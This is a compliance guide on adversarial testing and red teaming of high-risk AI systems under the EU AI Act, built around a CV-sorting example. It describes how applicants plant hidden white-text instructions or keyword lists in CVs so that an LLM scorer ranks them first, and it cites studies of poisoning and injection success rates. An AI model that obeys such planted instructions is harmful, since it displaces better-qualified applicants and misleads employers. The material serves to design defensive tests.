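# Adversarial Testing and Test Records for High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act

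## What the Act requires to be tested, and whether that includes red teaming

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few practices, places few or no obligations on most uses of AI, and regulates a group of sensitive uses, called high-risk AI systems, through rules modelled on EU product safety law. Before a company may sell a high-risk system in the Union, it must test the system, document the tests and show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The main testing duties are in Articles 9 and 15. Neither article mentions adversarial testing, which is testing a system by deliberately attacking it, or red teaming, the usual name for such testing when people play the attackers. Whether the articles still require it is a matter of interpretation.

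### The systems, the people responsible and the dates

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is to have one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an introductory web page, gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. The second is to be a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if an outside body must assess the product. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. An Annex III system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but one that profiles people is always high-risk.

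Suppose a software firm builds a CV sorter and sells it under its own brand, and a supermarket chain uses it to shortlist cashiers. The firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The testing duties in Articles 9 and 15 fall on the firm. The sorter must also undergo a conformity assessment, which checks whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. For a CV sorter, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

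Two further terms come from engineering practice and do not appear in the Act. An evaluation harness is the software and procedures that run test cases against a system, score the results and record them. For the CV sorter, it could be a program that submits the same thousand CVs after every update, compares each ranking with one that experienced recruiters agreed on, and saves the outcome. A red-team battery is a fixed set of adversarial tests, grouped by attack technique, that testers can rerun. A small one could consist of fifty CVs that each contain an instruction to rank the applicant first, written in white text on a white background.

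None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Recital 40 of the amending law (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law) attributes the change to delays in technical standards, guidance and setting up the national authorities that have to supervise the rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by its research service in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management.

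The new dates do not apply to some systems. If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Machinery now falls under its own regulation, which is to receive matching AI requirements by August 2028. For other Annex I products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it may limit parts of Articles 9 to 15 in those cases. Manufacturers of products such as lifts or medical devices should therefore check what the Commission has specified before they plan any tests.

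### The testing duties in Articles 9 and 15

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the amending law changed neither article. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the product's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures until the remaining risk is acceptable.

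Article 9(6) requires testing to help the provider choose the right risk measures, and to ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and complies with the requirements of "this Section". The Section covers Articles 8 to 15, which include the security requirements, and much of the dispute over red teaming is about how to interpret those two words. Article 9(7) permits tests in real-world conditions, such as a supervised trial with a live employer, but does not require them.

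Paragraph 8 requires the provider to test at suitable points during development, and in any event before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. A metric is the quantity the provider measures, and a probabilistic threshold is a limit on how often something may happen. For the CV sorter, the provider might write down before any test that no more than two in a hundred doctored CVs may climb more than five places in the ranking. The Act does not set such a number. A provider that picks the limit after running the test has broken paragraph 8, even if the result is good.

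Article 15 requires the system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. Again there are no figures, and Article 15(2) only has the Commission encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to unwanted changes in a model's output, whether or not anyone causes them on purpose. The Act instead divides this between two provisions. Article 15(4), on robustness, covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, such as a CV with a garbled date. Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, covers outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change the system's use, outputs or performance. If a test report files attack results under "robustness", an assessor may not find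 the evidence on Article 15(5), even if the engineering is sound.

### The attacks that Article 15(5) covers

Article 15(5) lists five types of attack or weakness for a provider's technical defences to address. The Act briefly describes the first three but does not describe the last two, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, so the descriptions here rely partly on ordinary technical usage.

- Data poisoning: an attacker alters the training data so that the model learns something false, for example by slipping in invented hiring records that make graduates of one college look like ideal employees.
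- Model poisoning: an attacker tampers with a ready-made component, such as a language model on a public download site, before the provider builds on it.
- Adversarial examples, or model evasion: an attacker crafts an input that makes the finished model go wrong, such as a CV with a pattern of keywords that the sorter overrates.
- Confidentiality attacks: an attacker uses the system's answers to extract information that should stay secret, such as personal details from the CVs in the training data.
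- Model flaws: the model has a weakness of its own that an attacker can exploit, such as a score that jumps whenever a field is empty.

Prompt injection is missing from this list, although it is often the first attack worth trying on a system that contains a large language model. The model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, with no reliable separation between them. An attacker can type a hostile instruction into the system (direct prompt injection) or plant it (indirect prompt injection) in something the system will read later, such as a web page, an email or the white text in the doctored CV. *prEN 18282*, a draft standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, covers the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems and has a separate clause on threats to generative models, including large language models.

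The omission matters little in law, because a hostile prompt is an input designed to make the model err, which is how Article 15(5) describes adversarial examples. The list of five also covers only what defences must include "where appropriate", so other attacks can count too. It is harder to settle who counts as an attacker. Article 15(5) concerns "unauthorised third parties", which plainly includes the job applicant with the white text. A recruiter at the supermarket chain who prompts the sorter to bypass its own limits is an authorised user, so that case fits better under the reasonably foreseeable misuse in Article 9. Tests that cover only attacks by outsiders will miss this kind of misuse.

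### Whether red teaming is compulsory

The Act explicitly requires adversarial testing for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, but its chapter on high-risk systems contains no similar duties. Models with systemic risk are the most capable models, whose failures could spread across the Union market. Article 55 requires their providers to evaluate the model, and to conduct and document adversarial testing as part of that evaluation. Annex XI requires the model's documentation to describe the measures for internal or external adversarial testing, and gives red teaming as an example. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

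A provider's lawyer could reasonably argue that the Act does not require red teaming for high-risk systems. Lawmakers included "adversarial testing" in Article 55 but not in Articles 9 and 15, presumably on purpose. They had another opportunity to add it in 2026, but the European Union's amending law mentions red-teaming only in recital 13, which keeps the new ban on AI-generated child abuse material from blocking tests of compliance with that ban. The wording of Article 15(5) is also flexible. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, pointed out in April 2024 that the security measures need only suit the risks and circumstances. Recital 76, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives "security controls" as its example of a suitable measure, and controls are defences, not tests. Article 17 favours the provider even more, because a provider that does not apply harmonised standards in full must set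 out how it will ensure compliance but can choose the means. On this view, a provider could satisfy Article 15(5) with design analysis, strict control over its data sources, access restrictions or a mathematical proof that small changes to an input cannot alter the output.

The argument that the Act does require red teaming starts from Article 9(6). Testing must ensure compliance with the requirements of the Section, and these include resilience against attack. It is hard to see how a provider could test that without attacking the system. Article 13 supports this reading. It requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider has "tested and validated" the system, so the drafters evidently assumed there would be a cybersecurity test. Article 8 adds that compliance must take account of the generally acknowledged state of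 the art, which for systems built on language models now includes trying to break them. The compliance checklist *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, counts completed robustness test reports among the ways to show that a system complies, but it has no legal force.

Article 9(6) cannot mean that every requirement in the Section needs a measured test, because the Section also includes duties to write technical documentation and keep logs, and nobody would test a document against a probabilistic threshold. It must mean something closer to "test whatever testing can show". This objection to a literal reading weakens the argument from Article 9(6) less than it seems to, because testing can show resilience to attack, at least in part.

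Article 15's silence on red teaming is weak evidence that lawmakers meant to excuse providers of high-risk systems from it. Article 55 specifies what model providers must do, but the high-risk chapter follows the usual approach of EU product law, which states what the product must achieve and leaves the methods to technical standards. One would therefore not expect Article 15 to name a test method. A provider also cannot simply rely on the adversarial tests that a model developer ran under Article 55, because those tests look for systemic risks in the model, and the white-text CV is a fault in one hiring product. The amended Article 25 does require the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs, which should make it easier for the provider to run its own tests.

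A new paragraph in Article 42 deems a system to comply with the Act's cybersecurity requirements if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, and meets the conditions in that law. The provider can then use its evidence under that law to show compliance with Article 15(5). Accuracy, robustness and the risks of misuse under Article 9 still need testing, because the new paragraph covers only cybersecurity.

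The better reading is that the Act requires a provider to run adversarial tests wherever an attack is a realistic risk and testing could reveal something about it, but does not require any particular exercise called red teaming. The amount of work depends on the system. A CV sorter that uses a language model reads documents from strangers, so a provider that did not test it for prompt injection before release would struggle to defend its file. A small credit-scoring model that reads ten numbers from a bank's own records takes in no free text, so its provider can explain in a paragraph why prompt injection does not apply. The provider should still check whether an applicant can shift the score by misreporting income, since that is a form of evasion.

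The CEN-CENELEC draft standard takes a similar position. Its contents list includes clauses on adversarial testing (11.5) and "composite and red-team testing" (11.8), both under verification and testing requirements. The introduction lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if the provider can justify them in the technical documentation. Attack tests are therefore the normal case under the draft, and a provider that departs from them is expected to give a written reason. The text is an enquiry draft from May 2026 and may change, and even a final standard is voluntary, but it is the clearest indication so far of what an assessor may come to expect.

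The Commission could settle much of the argument by issuing guidelines on the application of Articles 8 to 15. Article 96 requires it to do so, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have issued them. It has published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (European Commission, 2026), dated 19 May and open to comment until 23 June. That draft deals only with whether a system is high-risk, as Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*. Heise's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, a German news report from the same month, said that further guidelines on meeting the requirements were already being prepared. The amended Article 96 gives no deadline for them, although recital 40 calls on the Commission to have its support measures ready "in due time".

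## Choosing the assessment route and the standards to test against

A provider should find out who will assess its tests before it designs them. The firm that makes the CV sorter assesses its own tests. The maker of a face-recognition system usually has to satisfy a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state, which can demand more tests or run some itself. Article 43 of the Act determines which route applies. For some systems, the route depends on whether the EU has finished its technical standards, and most are unfinished.

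### Finding the route

A provider can find its route in four steps.

1. Look in Annex I. If the system belongs to a product in Section B of that annex (cars, aircraft and now machinery), Article 43 does not apply, and the provider follows the law on that product. If the product is in Section A (toys, lifts and medical devices, for instance), the provider follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law, with additions from the AI Act. This holds even if the system also has a use listed in Annex III.
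2. If the system is high-risk only because of Annex III, check whether it falls under point 1, on biometrics. That point covers identifying people remotely, sorting them by sensitive traits and recognising their emotions. The provider may assess such a system itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. Otherwise it needs a notified body.
3. For everything else in Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring, use internal control.
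4. If the route leads to a notified body, check who supervises the system. For some systems the provider must apply to the Commission, and for some public-sector uses an authority does the notified body's work.

Most providers of Annex III systems will stop at step 3. Under internal control, described in Annex VI, the provider carries out the checks alone. It compares its quality management system with Article 17, examines the technical documentation against Articles 8 to 15, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. The provider may hire outside testers, but their report then becomes part of the provider's own evidence. It cannot opt for a notified body's certificate instead, because Article 43(2) prescribes internal control for these uses. The Commission can change that by delegated act.

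The choice is harder for biometric systems because it depends on which standards exist and how fully the provider has applied them. For example, the provider of a system that picks out banned gamblers from camera images at a casino door may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards to show compliance with Articles 8 to 15. It can also show compliance by applying common specifications, which the Commission may adopt when standards are missing or inadequate. If neither exists, or if the provider has applied only part of a standard, it must use the notified-body procedure in Annex VII.

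That choice is not yet available in practice. The only harmonised standard with legal effect covers quality management, which is a duty under Article 17, not a requirement under Articles 8 to 15. The Commission does not appear to have adopted any common specifications either. A biometric provider that had to decide in December 2026 would need a notified body.

For Section A products, the amended Article 43(3) adds points 3 and 5 of Annex VII to the product assessment, which already included the Annex's parts on examining the technical documentation. Under the added points, the notified body assesses the quality management system and continues to check it afterwards. Recital 18 of the amending law describes this as a technical correction, and it lets a manufacturer build the AI duties into the quality system it already runs. A maker of medical devices should still expect an auditor to ask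 how it plans and controls its AI tests, as well as what the results were.

Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards. Under Article 43(3), manufacturers of products containing high-risk AI can still do this only if they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The same subparagraph also says that the high-risk classification does not affect the manufacturer's choice of procedure. It is not safe to read this as removing the condition, because the condition is the more specific rule and recital 20 describes manufacturers who rely on standards for both laws. Without the AI standards, this option too is unavailable for now.

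### When the AI Office is in charge

Under the amended Article 75, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises two groups of systems: those built on a general-purpose AI model by the same company or corporate group that developed the model, and those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions to the first group include Annex I products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions.

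Supervision by the AI Office does not by itself change the assessment route. If a model developer builds a CV sorter on its own model, the AI Office supervises the sorter, but the developer still uses internal control. Article 75(1e) matters only where Article 43 requires a third-party assessment, which within Annex III is limited to biometrics. If the same developer built the casino system on its own model, the developer would apply to the Commission, which must entrust the tests and assessment to a notified body acting on its behalf. The developer pays that body directly, but the Commission apparently chooses it, whereas under Annex VII a provider normally chooses its own.

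Step 4 also covers biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions. For these systems, the market surveillance authority, the public body that checks systems already on the market, acts as the notified body.

### Notified bodies and the systems they may assess

An organisation that wants to become a notified body applies to its country's notifying authority, which checks requirements such as independence and competence. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, using codes from Annex XIV, added in 2026, to specify which kinds of system the body may assess.

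- AIP codes refer to the product laws in Section A of Annex I. AIP 0111, for example, stands for medical devices.
- AIB codes cover the three kinds of biometric system: remote identification (0201), categorisation (0202) and emotion recognition (0203).
- AIH codes describe the technology. There are separate codes for rule-based systems, for machine learning on structured data, on signals and audio, on text and on images, and for systems that learn from their environment. Generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models, is AIH 0301. AIH 0401 is for emerging technologies that no other code covers, "including Agentic AI".

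A provider has to match its system to a combination of codes. Software that looks for tumours on scans needs a body with AIP 0111 and AIH 0204, the code for images and video. If the manufacturer later adds a language model that drafts the radiologist's report, the body will presumably need AIH 0301 as well. It is unclear which code covers agents that run on a general-purpose model. The annex names agentic AI under AIH 0401, which is for technologies "not covered by other codes", but these agents already fit AIH 0301, so on a strict reading they cannot fall under AIH 0401. Until the Commission clarifies this, the cautious course is to look for a body that holds both codes.

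Finding any such body may be the larger problem. Nobody appears to have published a count of bodies designated under the Act. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, has argued that designation can begin only once the EU and the member states have adopted implementing acts, perhaps in early 2027. If that is right, the number in December 2026 is zero or close to it. Team-NB's members stand to gain from an easier path to designation, but its timing argument is hard to fault because bodies must obtain designation and then assess every device before August 2028.

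The amending law eases the shortage for Annex I products. A body already designated under a product law may also assess the AI requirements if its existing notification shows that it meets certain conditions in Article 31. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Recital 18 describes this power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it six months before the Annex I duties begin. Article 43(3) sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power, and the article prevails over the recital. A manufacturer should still ask its notified body whether it has applied, and for which codes.

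The temporary power covers only Annex I products, so it does not help biometric providers. Their duties also start earlier, on 2 December 2027. If designations begin in early 2027, a private company selling face recognition will have less than a year to find a notified body, submit its file and respond to questions.

### What a harmonised standard does for a provider

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to turn legal requirements into technical ones. A provider that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat the system as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers. The Commission's Q&A page *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes* explains that authorities then bear the burden of disproving conformity.

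The presumption starts only when the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, cites the standard, even if the standard was finished earlier. The Commission reviews each published standard against the Act before allowing the citation. Each cited standard has an annex matching its clauses to provisions of the Act, and the presumption covers only those provisions. A provider that fully follows a standard may therefore still have to demonstrate most of its compliance by other means.

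International standards do not confer the presumption of conformity on their own. According to the Commission's page, a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, does not prove compliance with the Act, though many companies already hold one and salespeople may offer it as proof. The standard's aims and definitions do not match the quality management system in Article 17, so the Commission asked for a separate European standard.

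### Which standards are ready

| Subject | Standard | Provision of the Act | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Article 17 | Published and cited in the Official Journal |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Article 9 | Draft, public enquiry from May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Article 12 | Draft, public enquiry from May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Article 15(5) | Draft, public enquiry from May 2026 |
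| Accuracy and robustness | Unclear | Article 15(1) to (4) | No general standard identified |

The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for EN 18286 with a sample of its draft, records that formal approval closed on 11 June 2026. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), a report on a Spanish engineering portal, the Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal on 19 October. The draft had clauses on verification and validation, documented information and changes to systems. The CV-sorter firm can use the standard to organise its testing, but following it creates no presumption that the sorter resists white text in a CV.

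The other three were still drafts when the European Parliament's research service updated its timeline on 21 October 2026, and there is no sign of a citation since. To speed up the process, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that they can publish a draft without a formal vote if its public enquiry ends positively. They then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. A provider may therefore have to work with a first edition with known, uncorrected faults, and should expect a revision soon afterwards.

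EN 18286 took about a year from enquiry draft to citation. At the same pace, the three May drafts would reach the Official Journal around May 2027, some seven months before the Annex III duties begin. That is a guess from one case, and the risk management draft, prEN 18228, has already run into difficulties. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the drafters finished it in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the enquiry, with a revised scope. Outsiders have trouble following such changes. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, called for more openness in how the standards bodies work.

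The main gap in the standards is accuracy and robustness. The Commission asked for specifications on both, and an older data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official site on quality and standards, assigns them to prEN 18229-2. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from July, uses that number for a draft on transparency, and none of the European titles it lists mention robustness. It names only 17 of the committee's 35 unfinished projects, so a robustness draft may exist under another number. One listed draft, prEN 18281, covers accuracy in computer vision, which is useful for the casino system but not for the CV sorter.

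International work fills part of the gap as engineering guidance. The ISO/IEC 24029 series, on assessing the robustness of neural networks, is available. The July sheet lists the following as still under development: ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating the accuracy of language-processing systems; ISO/IEC 4213, on measuring performance in tasks such as classification and recommendation; and the ISO/IEC 42119 series, "Testing of AI". An international method of red teaming would naturally belong in the 42119 series, but the series does not yet offer a finished standard that a provider can cite as the agreed method it followed.

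### Using the Cyber Resilience Act for Article 15

Article 42(3) lets compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act count for Article 15(5) even though the standard is missing, but only under strict conditions.

The system must first fall within the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software products and the remote processing they depend on. This includes software that an employer installs on its own computers, but generally not a CV sorter that exists only as a website. Medical devices are excluded because they have their own rules.

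Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act sets three conditions for this shortcut. The product and the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities must both meet that law's security requirements, and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires. Because of the last condition, most of the work that the shortcut appears to save must still be done. A declaration based only on encrypted connections, access controls and timely security updates cannot demonstrate protection against poisoned training data or hostile prompts. Recital 19 of the amending law confirms that the shortcut works only "in so far as" the declaration covers the requirements of Article 15.

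In practice the provider still needs the adversarial tests but avoids duplication. The timing is awkward because the Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, applies in full from 11 December 2027, nine days after the duties for Annex III systems begin. Its standards are also only starting to appear, the first of them on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The Commission has planned guidelines on how the two laws fit together, according to a document on IPEX, the information exchange of the EU's parliaments.

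### Working without finished standards

The CV-sorter firm can still use internal control despite the delay, because that route does not depend on harmonised standards. Without them, the firm loses the presumption of conformity and must itself show that its system meets the requirements. Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, requires a provider that has not applied harmonised standards to describe in detail how it met each requirement and to list any other standards or specifications it used.

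The simplest way to do this is a table with a row for each requirement. One row might list Article 15(5) as the requirement, the May 2026 draft of prEN 18282 as the specification, and the fifty doctored CVs as the test, with a sentence on any point where the firm departed from the draft and why. The row includes the draft's date because the draft may still change. Draft numbers can change too, so the firm should label its tests by article of the Act instead. The number prEN 18229-2 was used for robustness a year or two ago but is now used for transparency, so robustness tests filed under it then are now mislabelled.

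For robustness, the firm has no European text to use, so it can apply ISO/IEC 24029 if the sorter contains a neural network and explain in the file why the method suits it. It can adopt EN 18286 now and have the presumption of conformity for the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers. When the final versions of the other standards appear, it should compare them with the drafts it used and run new tests only where the differences require them.

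A biometric provider is less able to wait for the standards. It should plan for Annex VII and treat internal control as an option if the full set of standards arrives in time, because a file prepared for a notified body will also work for internal control, but the reverse may not be true. Manufacturers of Annex I products should discuss the same questions with their notified body now, and can expect Commission guidelines on combining the two sets of rules by 1 August 2027.

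## Writing the test plan and setting the pass marks

Before testing, a provider writes a test plan that sets out which attacks it will try, how many times, and what result will count as a pass. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18228, defines the plan as a detailed description of test objectives and "the means and schedule for achieving them", and places it in the provider's risk management file. Article 9(8) requires the plan to come before the test, so the plan should carry a date to prove that it did.

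The other draft standard, prEN 18282 on cybersecurity, offers a sensible order for writing the plan. Its headings run from a framework (clause 5) through the system's circumstances and assets (6), vulnerabilities (7), threats (8), risks (9) and defences (10) to testing (11). The contents list, introduction, scope and many of the definitions are free to read, but CEN's members sell the full clauses, and a provider that wants to claim it followed the draft will have to buy them. The headings do not show what a provider has to write at each step, so the steps below are inferred from them and from ordinary security practice, except where a heading or definition is cited.

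### Purpose, circumstances and assets

Clause 5 has headings on "required outcomes" and on how threats, vulnerabilities and measures relate. The CV-sorter firm can start with two sentences. The first gives the sorter's intended purpose, which is to rank applications for shop jobs at a supermarket chain and pass the ten highest to a recruiter, who decides whom to interview. That purpose puts the sorter under point 4(a) of Annex III, which covers systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates. The second sentence gives the outcome the defences must achieve, which is that nobody gets into the top ten through text the recruiter cannot see.

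The firm's sorter sends each CV to a language model that another company trained and runs, and receives a score. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked through this arrangement with developers and compliance staff at a bank, and treat it as the hardest case for a recruitment tool. The supplier holds much of the technical information, so the plan should list what the firm does not know, such as how the supplier trained the model to handle hostile instructions.

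Clause 6 covers the operational context, the assets and the deployment circumstances. An asset is anything an attacker could usefully steal, alter or disable. Annex D of the draft lists AI-specific assets and is marked "normative", so a provider that follows the standard must work from that list. The sorter's assets include the ranking, the firm's instructions to the model, and the applicants' personal data. Three of the deployment circumstances will shape the tests: strangers write the input, each vacancy attracts about a hundred applications, and the recruiter sees only ten of them.

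### Weaknesses, attackers and risks

The draft puts vulnerabilities before threats, so the firm looks for weak points before asking who might exploit them. Punzi and colleagues divide a recruitment system into five stages, which make a convenient checklist.

1. Parsing extracts the text from the CV file. It may pick up text that a person looking at the page would never see.
2. Representation turns the text into numbers that a computer can compare. Padding a CV with keywords may shift them.
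3. Scoring compares the CV with the job. This is the stage open to prompt injection.
4. Shortlisting cuts the list at ten, so a tiny change in score can decide who gets in.
5. The recruiter makes the final decision but cannot notice a good candidate who is missing from the list.

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on CV screening, reduces the scoring weakness to one condition: some of the candidate's text ends up in the part of the prompt reserved for the operator's instructions. White text, tiny fonts and hidden metadata are all ways to get it there unseen.

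For clause 8, the firm needs a description of the attacker. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The attacker is an applicant who wants a better result without a human reader noticing. They know that employers use automated screening but have no access to the employer's system, and they control everything in the PDF, including colours, font sizes, layers and text placed off the page.

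Zhang and colleagues also examined 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment software company hireEZ and found hidden injections in about 1%. More than 90% of those contained no instruction to the model, only hidden material such as lists of skills. A test plan that covers only hidden commands would therefore miss most of the injections applicants use.

The terminology makes this mistake easy. Zhang and colleagues call both kinds prompt injection, but the CEN draft defines indirect prompt injection as an attack that "embeds instructions within data". A hidden list of skills contains no instructions, so the draft's category of model evasion fits it better. The firm should give each kind its own line in the plan.

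The test plan should also include a better-informed attacker. Clause 11.5.4 of the draft is headed "Attacker knowledge assumptions", which suggests that providers will have to state what they assume an attacker knows. Barach uses two sets of hidden messages, one with well-known wording and one that paraphrases it, as an attacker who had read the filter's rules would. The second set matters because a filter may work well only against the phrases its developers had in mind.

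Clause 9 combines these pieces into risk entries. A usable entry states the weakness, the attacker and the harm in one sentence: "An applicant hides text in a CV, the parser passes it to the model, the CV enters the top ten, and a better-qualified applicant loses an interview." Each entry needs a test or a written reason for not testing.

### Choosing the tests

Clause 11 divides testing into poisoning, adversarial, confidentiality and model-exploitation tests, followed by "composite and red-team testing" and acceptance criteria. The hidden-text attack belongs with the adversarial tests. The draft probably gives little detail on red teaming or acceptance criteria, because its contents list puts both on page 39, along with model exploitation and the start of clause 12. That leaves room for a few paragraphs at most, and a table of pass marks is unlikely to fit.

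A published mapping of the Act gives even less detail on red teaming. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) groups the Act's duties into 11 requirements with 48 sub-requirements, and assigns 66 verification activities to them. It classifies only 13 of the activities as tests, which measure behaviour, and the rest as controls, which check a process or safeguard. It also records whether each activity concerns the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product.

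The mapping lists seven activities for Article 15. Five are tests (stress testing, drift detection, deliberate fault injection, checks on the model's confidence scores, and red teaming), and two are controls (backup components and handover to a human). The full instruction for red teaming is "Examine whether adversarial testing is conducted to uncover vulnerabilities." It specifies no techniques, number of attempts or pass mark, so an assessor could tick it off after as few as ten attacks.

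The mapping was tried on a system at the Swedish vehicle maker Scania that monitors a vehicle's internal network for cyberattacks. It produced specific entries on who may override the system, how to version its rules and what to log. The red-teaming entry is again a single sentence. It records tests with synthetic attacks, including manipulated PTP messages, but gives no count, success rate or limit. The case is also a weak legal precedent, since Article 43 does not apply to vehicles. The CV-sorter firm can use the mapping to check that it hasn't missed any controls, but it will have to design the attacks itself.

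### Deciding what counts as a success

The attack success rate depends heavily on what counts as a success. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rank pools of ten invented CVs and counted any upward move as a success. When all ten candidates were equally qualified, one added sentence moved a CV up in about 86% of rounds with DeepSeek-V3.2. With GPT-4o-mini, a sentence of praise worked in 7% of rounds and a direct instruction in 60%. Both models are now old, so the rates do not carry over to a current product, but the experiment is still a useful guide to test design.

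Barach compares each CV containing hidden text with the same CV without it. The attack succeeds if the model obeys the hidden instruction, if the score rises by more than 10 points out of 100, or if the verdict improves to the most favourable class. The comparison avoids crediting the attack for a CV that would have done well anyway.

The sorter causes harm when a doctored CV moves onto the shortlist, for example from 11th to 10th place, and another candidate loses an interview. A climb from 60th to 50th harms nobody. The firm can therefore count an attack as successful when the clean CV ranks outside the top ten and the doctored version ranks inside it against the same rivals. This is a better metric than a fixed number of places climbed.

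The firm should mostly doctor CVs that rank just below tenth place when clean, because Baxi and colleagues found that added text could lift weaker candidates above stronger ones near decision thresholds. If the firm doctors only hopeless applications, almost none will reach the top ten and the sorter will look safe. Each pool should contain only one doctored CV, because in the same experiments the advantage shrank as more candidates cheated. For equally qualified candidates, it almost vanished once about 80% did so. A test that doctored every CV would therefore understate the danger.

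A language model may rank the same clean CV ninth in one run and twelfth in the next, so the firm should rank each clean CV several times and keep only those that stay outside the top ten in every run. The calculations below also assume that the scorer counts every success correctly.

### From a pass mark to a number of attempts

Suppose the firm decides that hidden-text attacks must succeed in fewer than 2% of attempts. Comparing the raw test result with 2% would be too lenient, because a bad system can pass by chance. If hidden text succeeds against a sorter 3% of the time, there is still a 22% chance that fifty attempts will all fail.

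The firm should instead compare the pass mark with an upper confidence bound, which is roughly the highest true success rate that still fits the results. A one-sided 95% bound is the true success rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 5% of the time. The sorter passes only if this bound is below 2%.

The simplest case is a test with no successes. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2%, that chance is 5.03% after 148 attempts and 4.93% after 149, so the firm needs at least 149 attempts without a success to bring it below 5%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points to a shortcut known as the rule of three, which says that when no attempt succeeds, the upper bound on *p* is approximately three divided by the number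 of attempts.

If some attempts succeed, the firm can use the Clopper-Pearson bound, which Kaur also recommends. For *k* successes in *n* attempts, it is the value of *p* that solves

P(*k* or fewer successes in *n* attempts) = 0.05.

The tester raises the assumed success rate until a result at least as good as the observed one would happen by luck only one time in twenty, then reports that rate as the bound. Any statistics package can calculate it. Three successes in 400 attempts give a bound of about 1.9%, which passes, while four give about 2.3%, which fails even though the raw rate is only 1%.

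| Successes allowed | Fewest independent attempts for a bound below 2% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 149 |
| 1 | 236 |
| 2 | 313 |
| 3 | 386 |
| 4 | 456 |

The shortest test takes the least work but often fails good systems. A sorter with a true attack success rate of 0.5%, well inside the limit, has only a 47% chance of getting through 149 attempts without a successful attack. If the plan has 400 attempts and allows three successes, the same sorter has an 86% chance of passing. A sorter whose true rate is exactly 2% has less than a 5% chance of passing either test, so the longer test does not make it easier for a bad system to pass.

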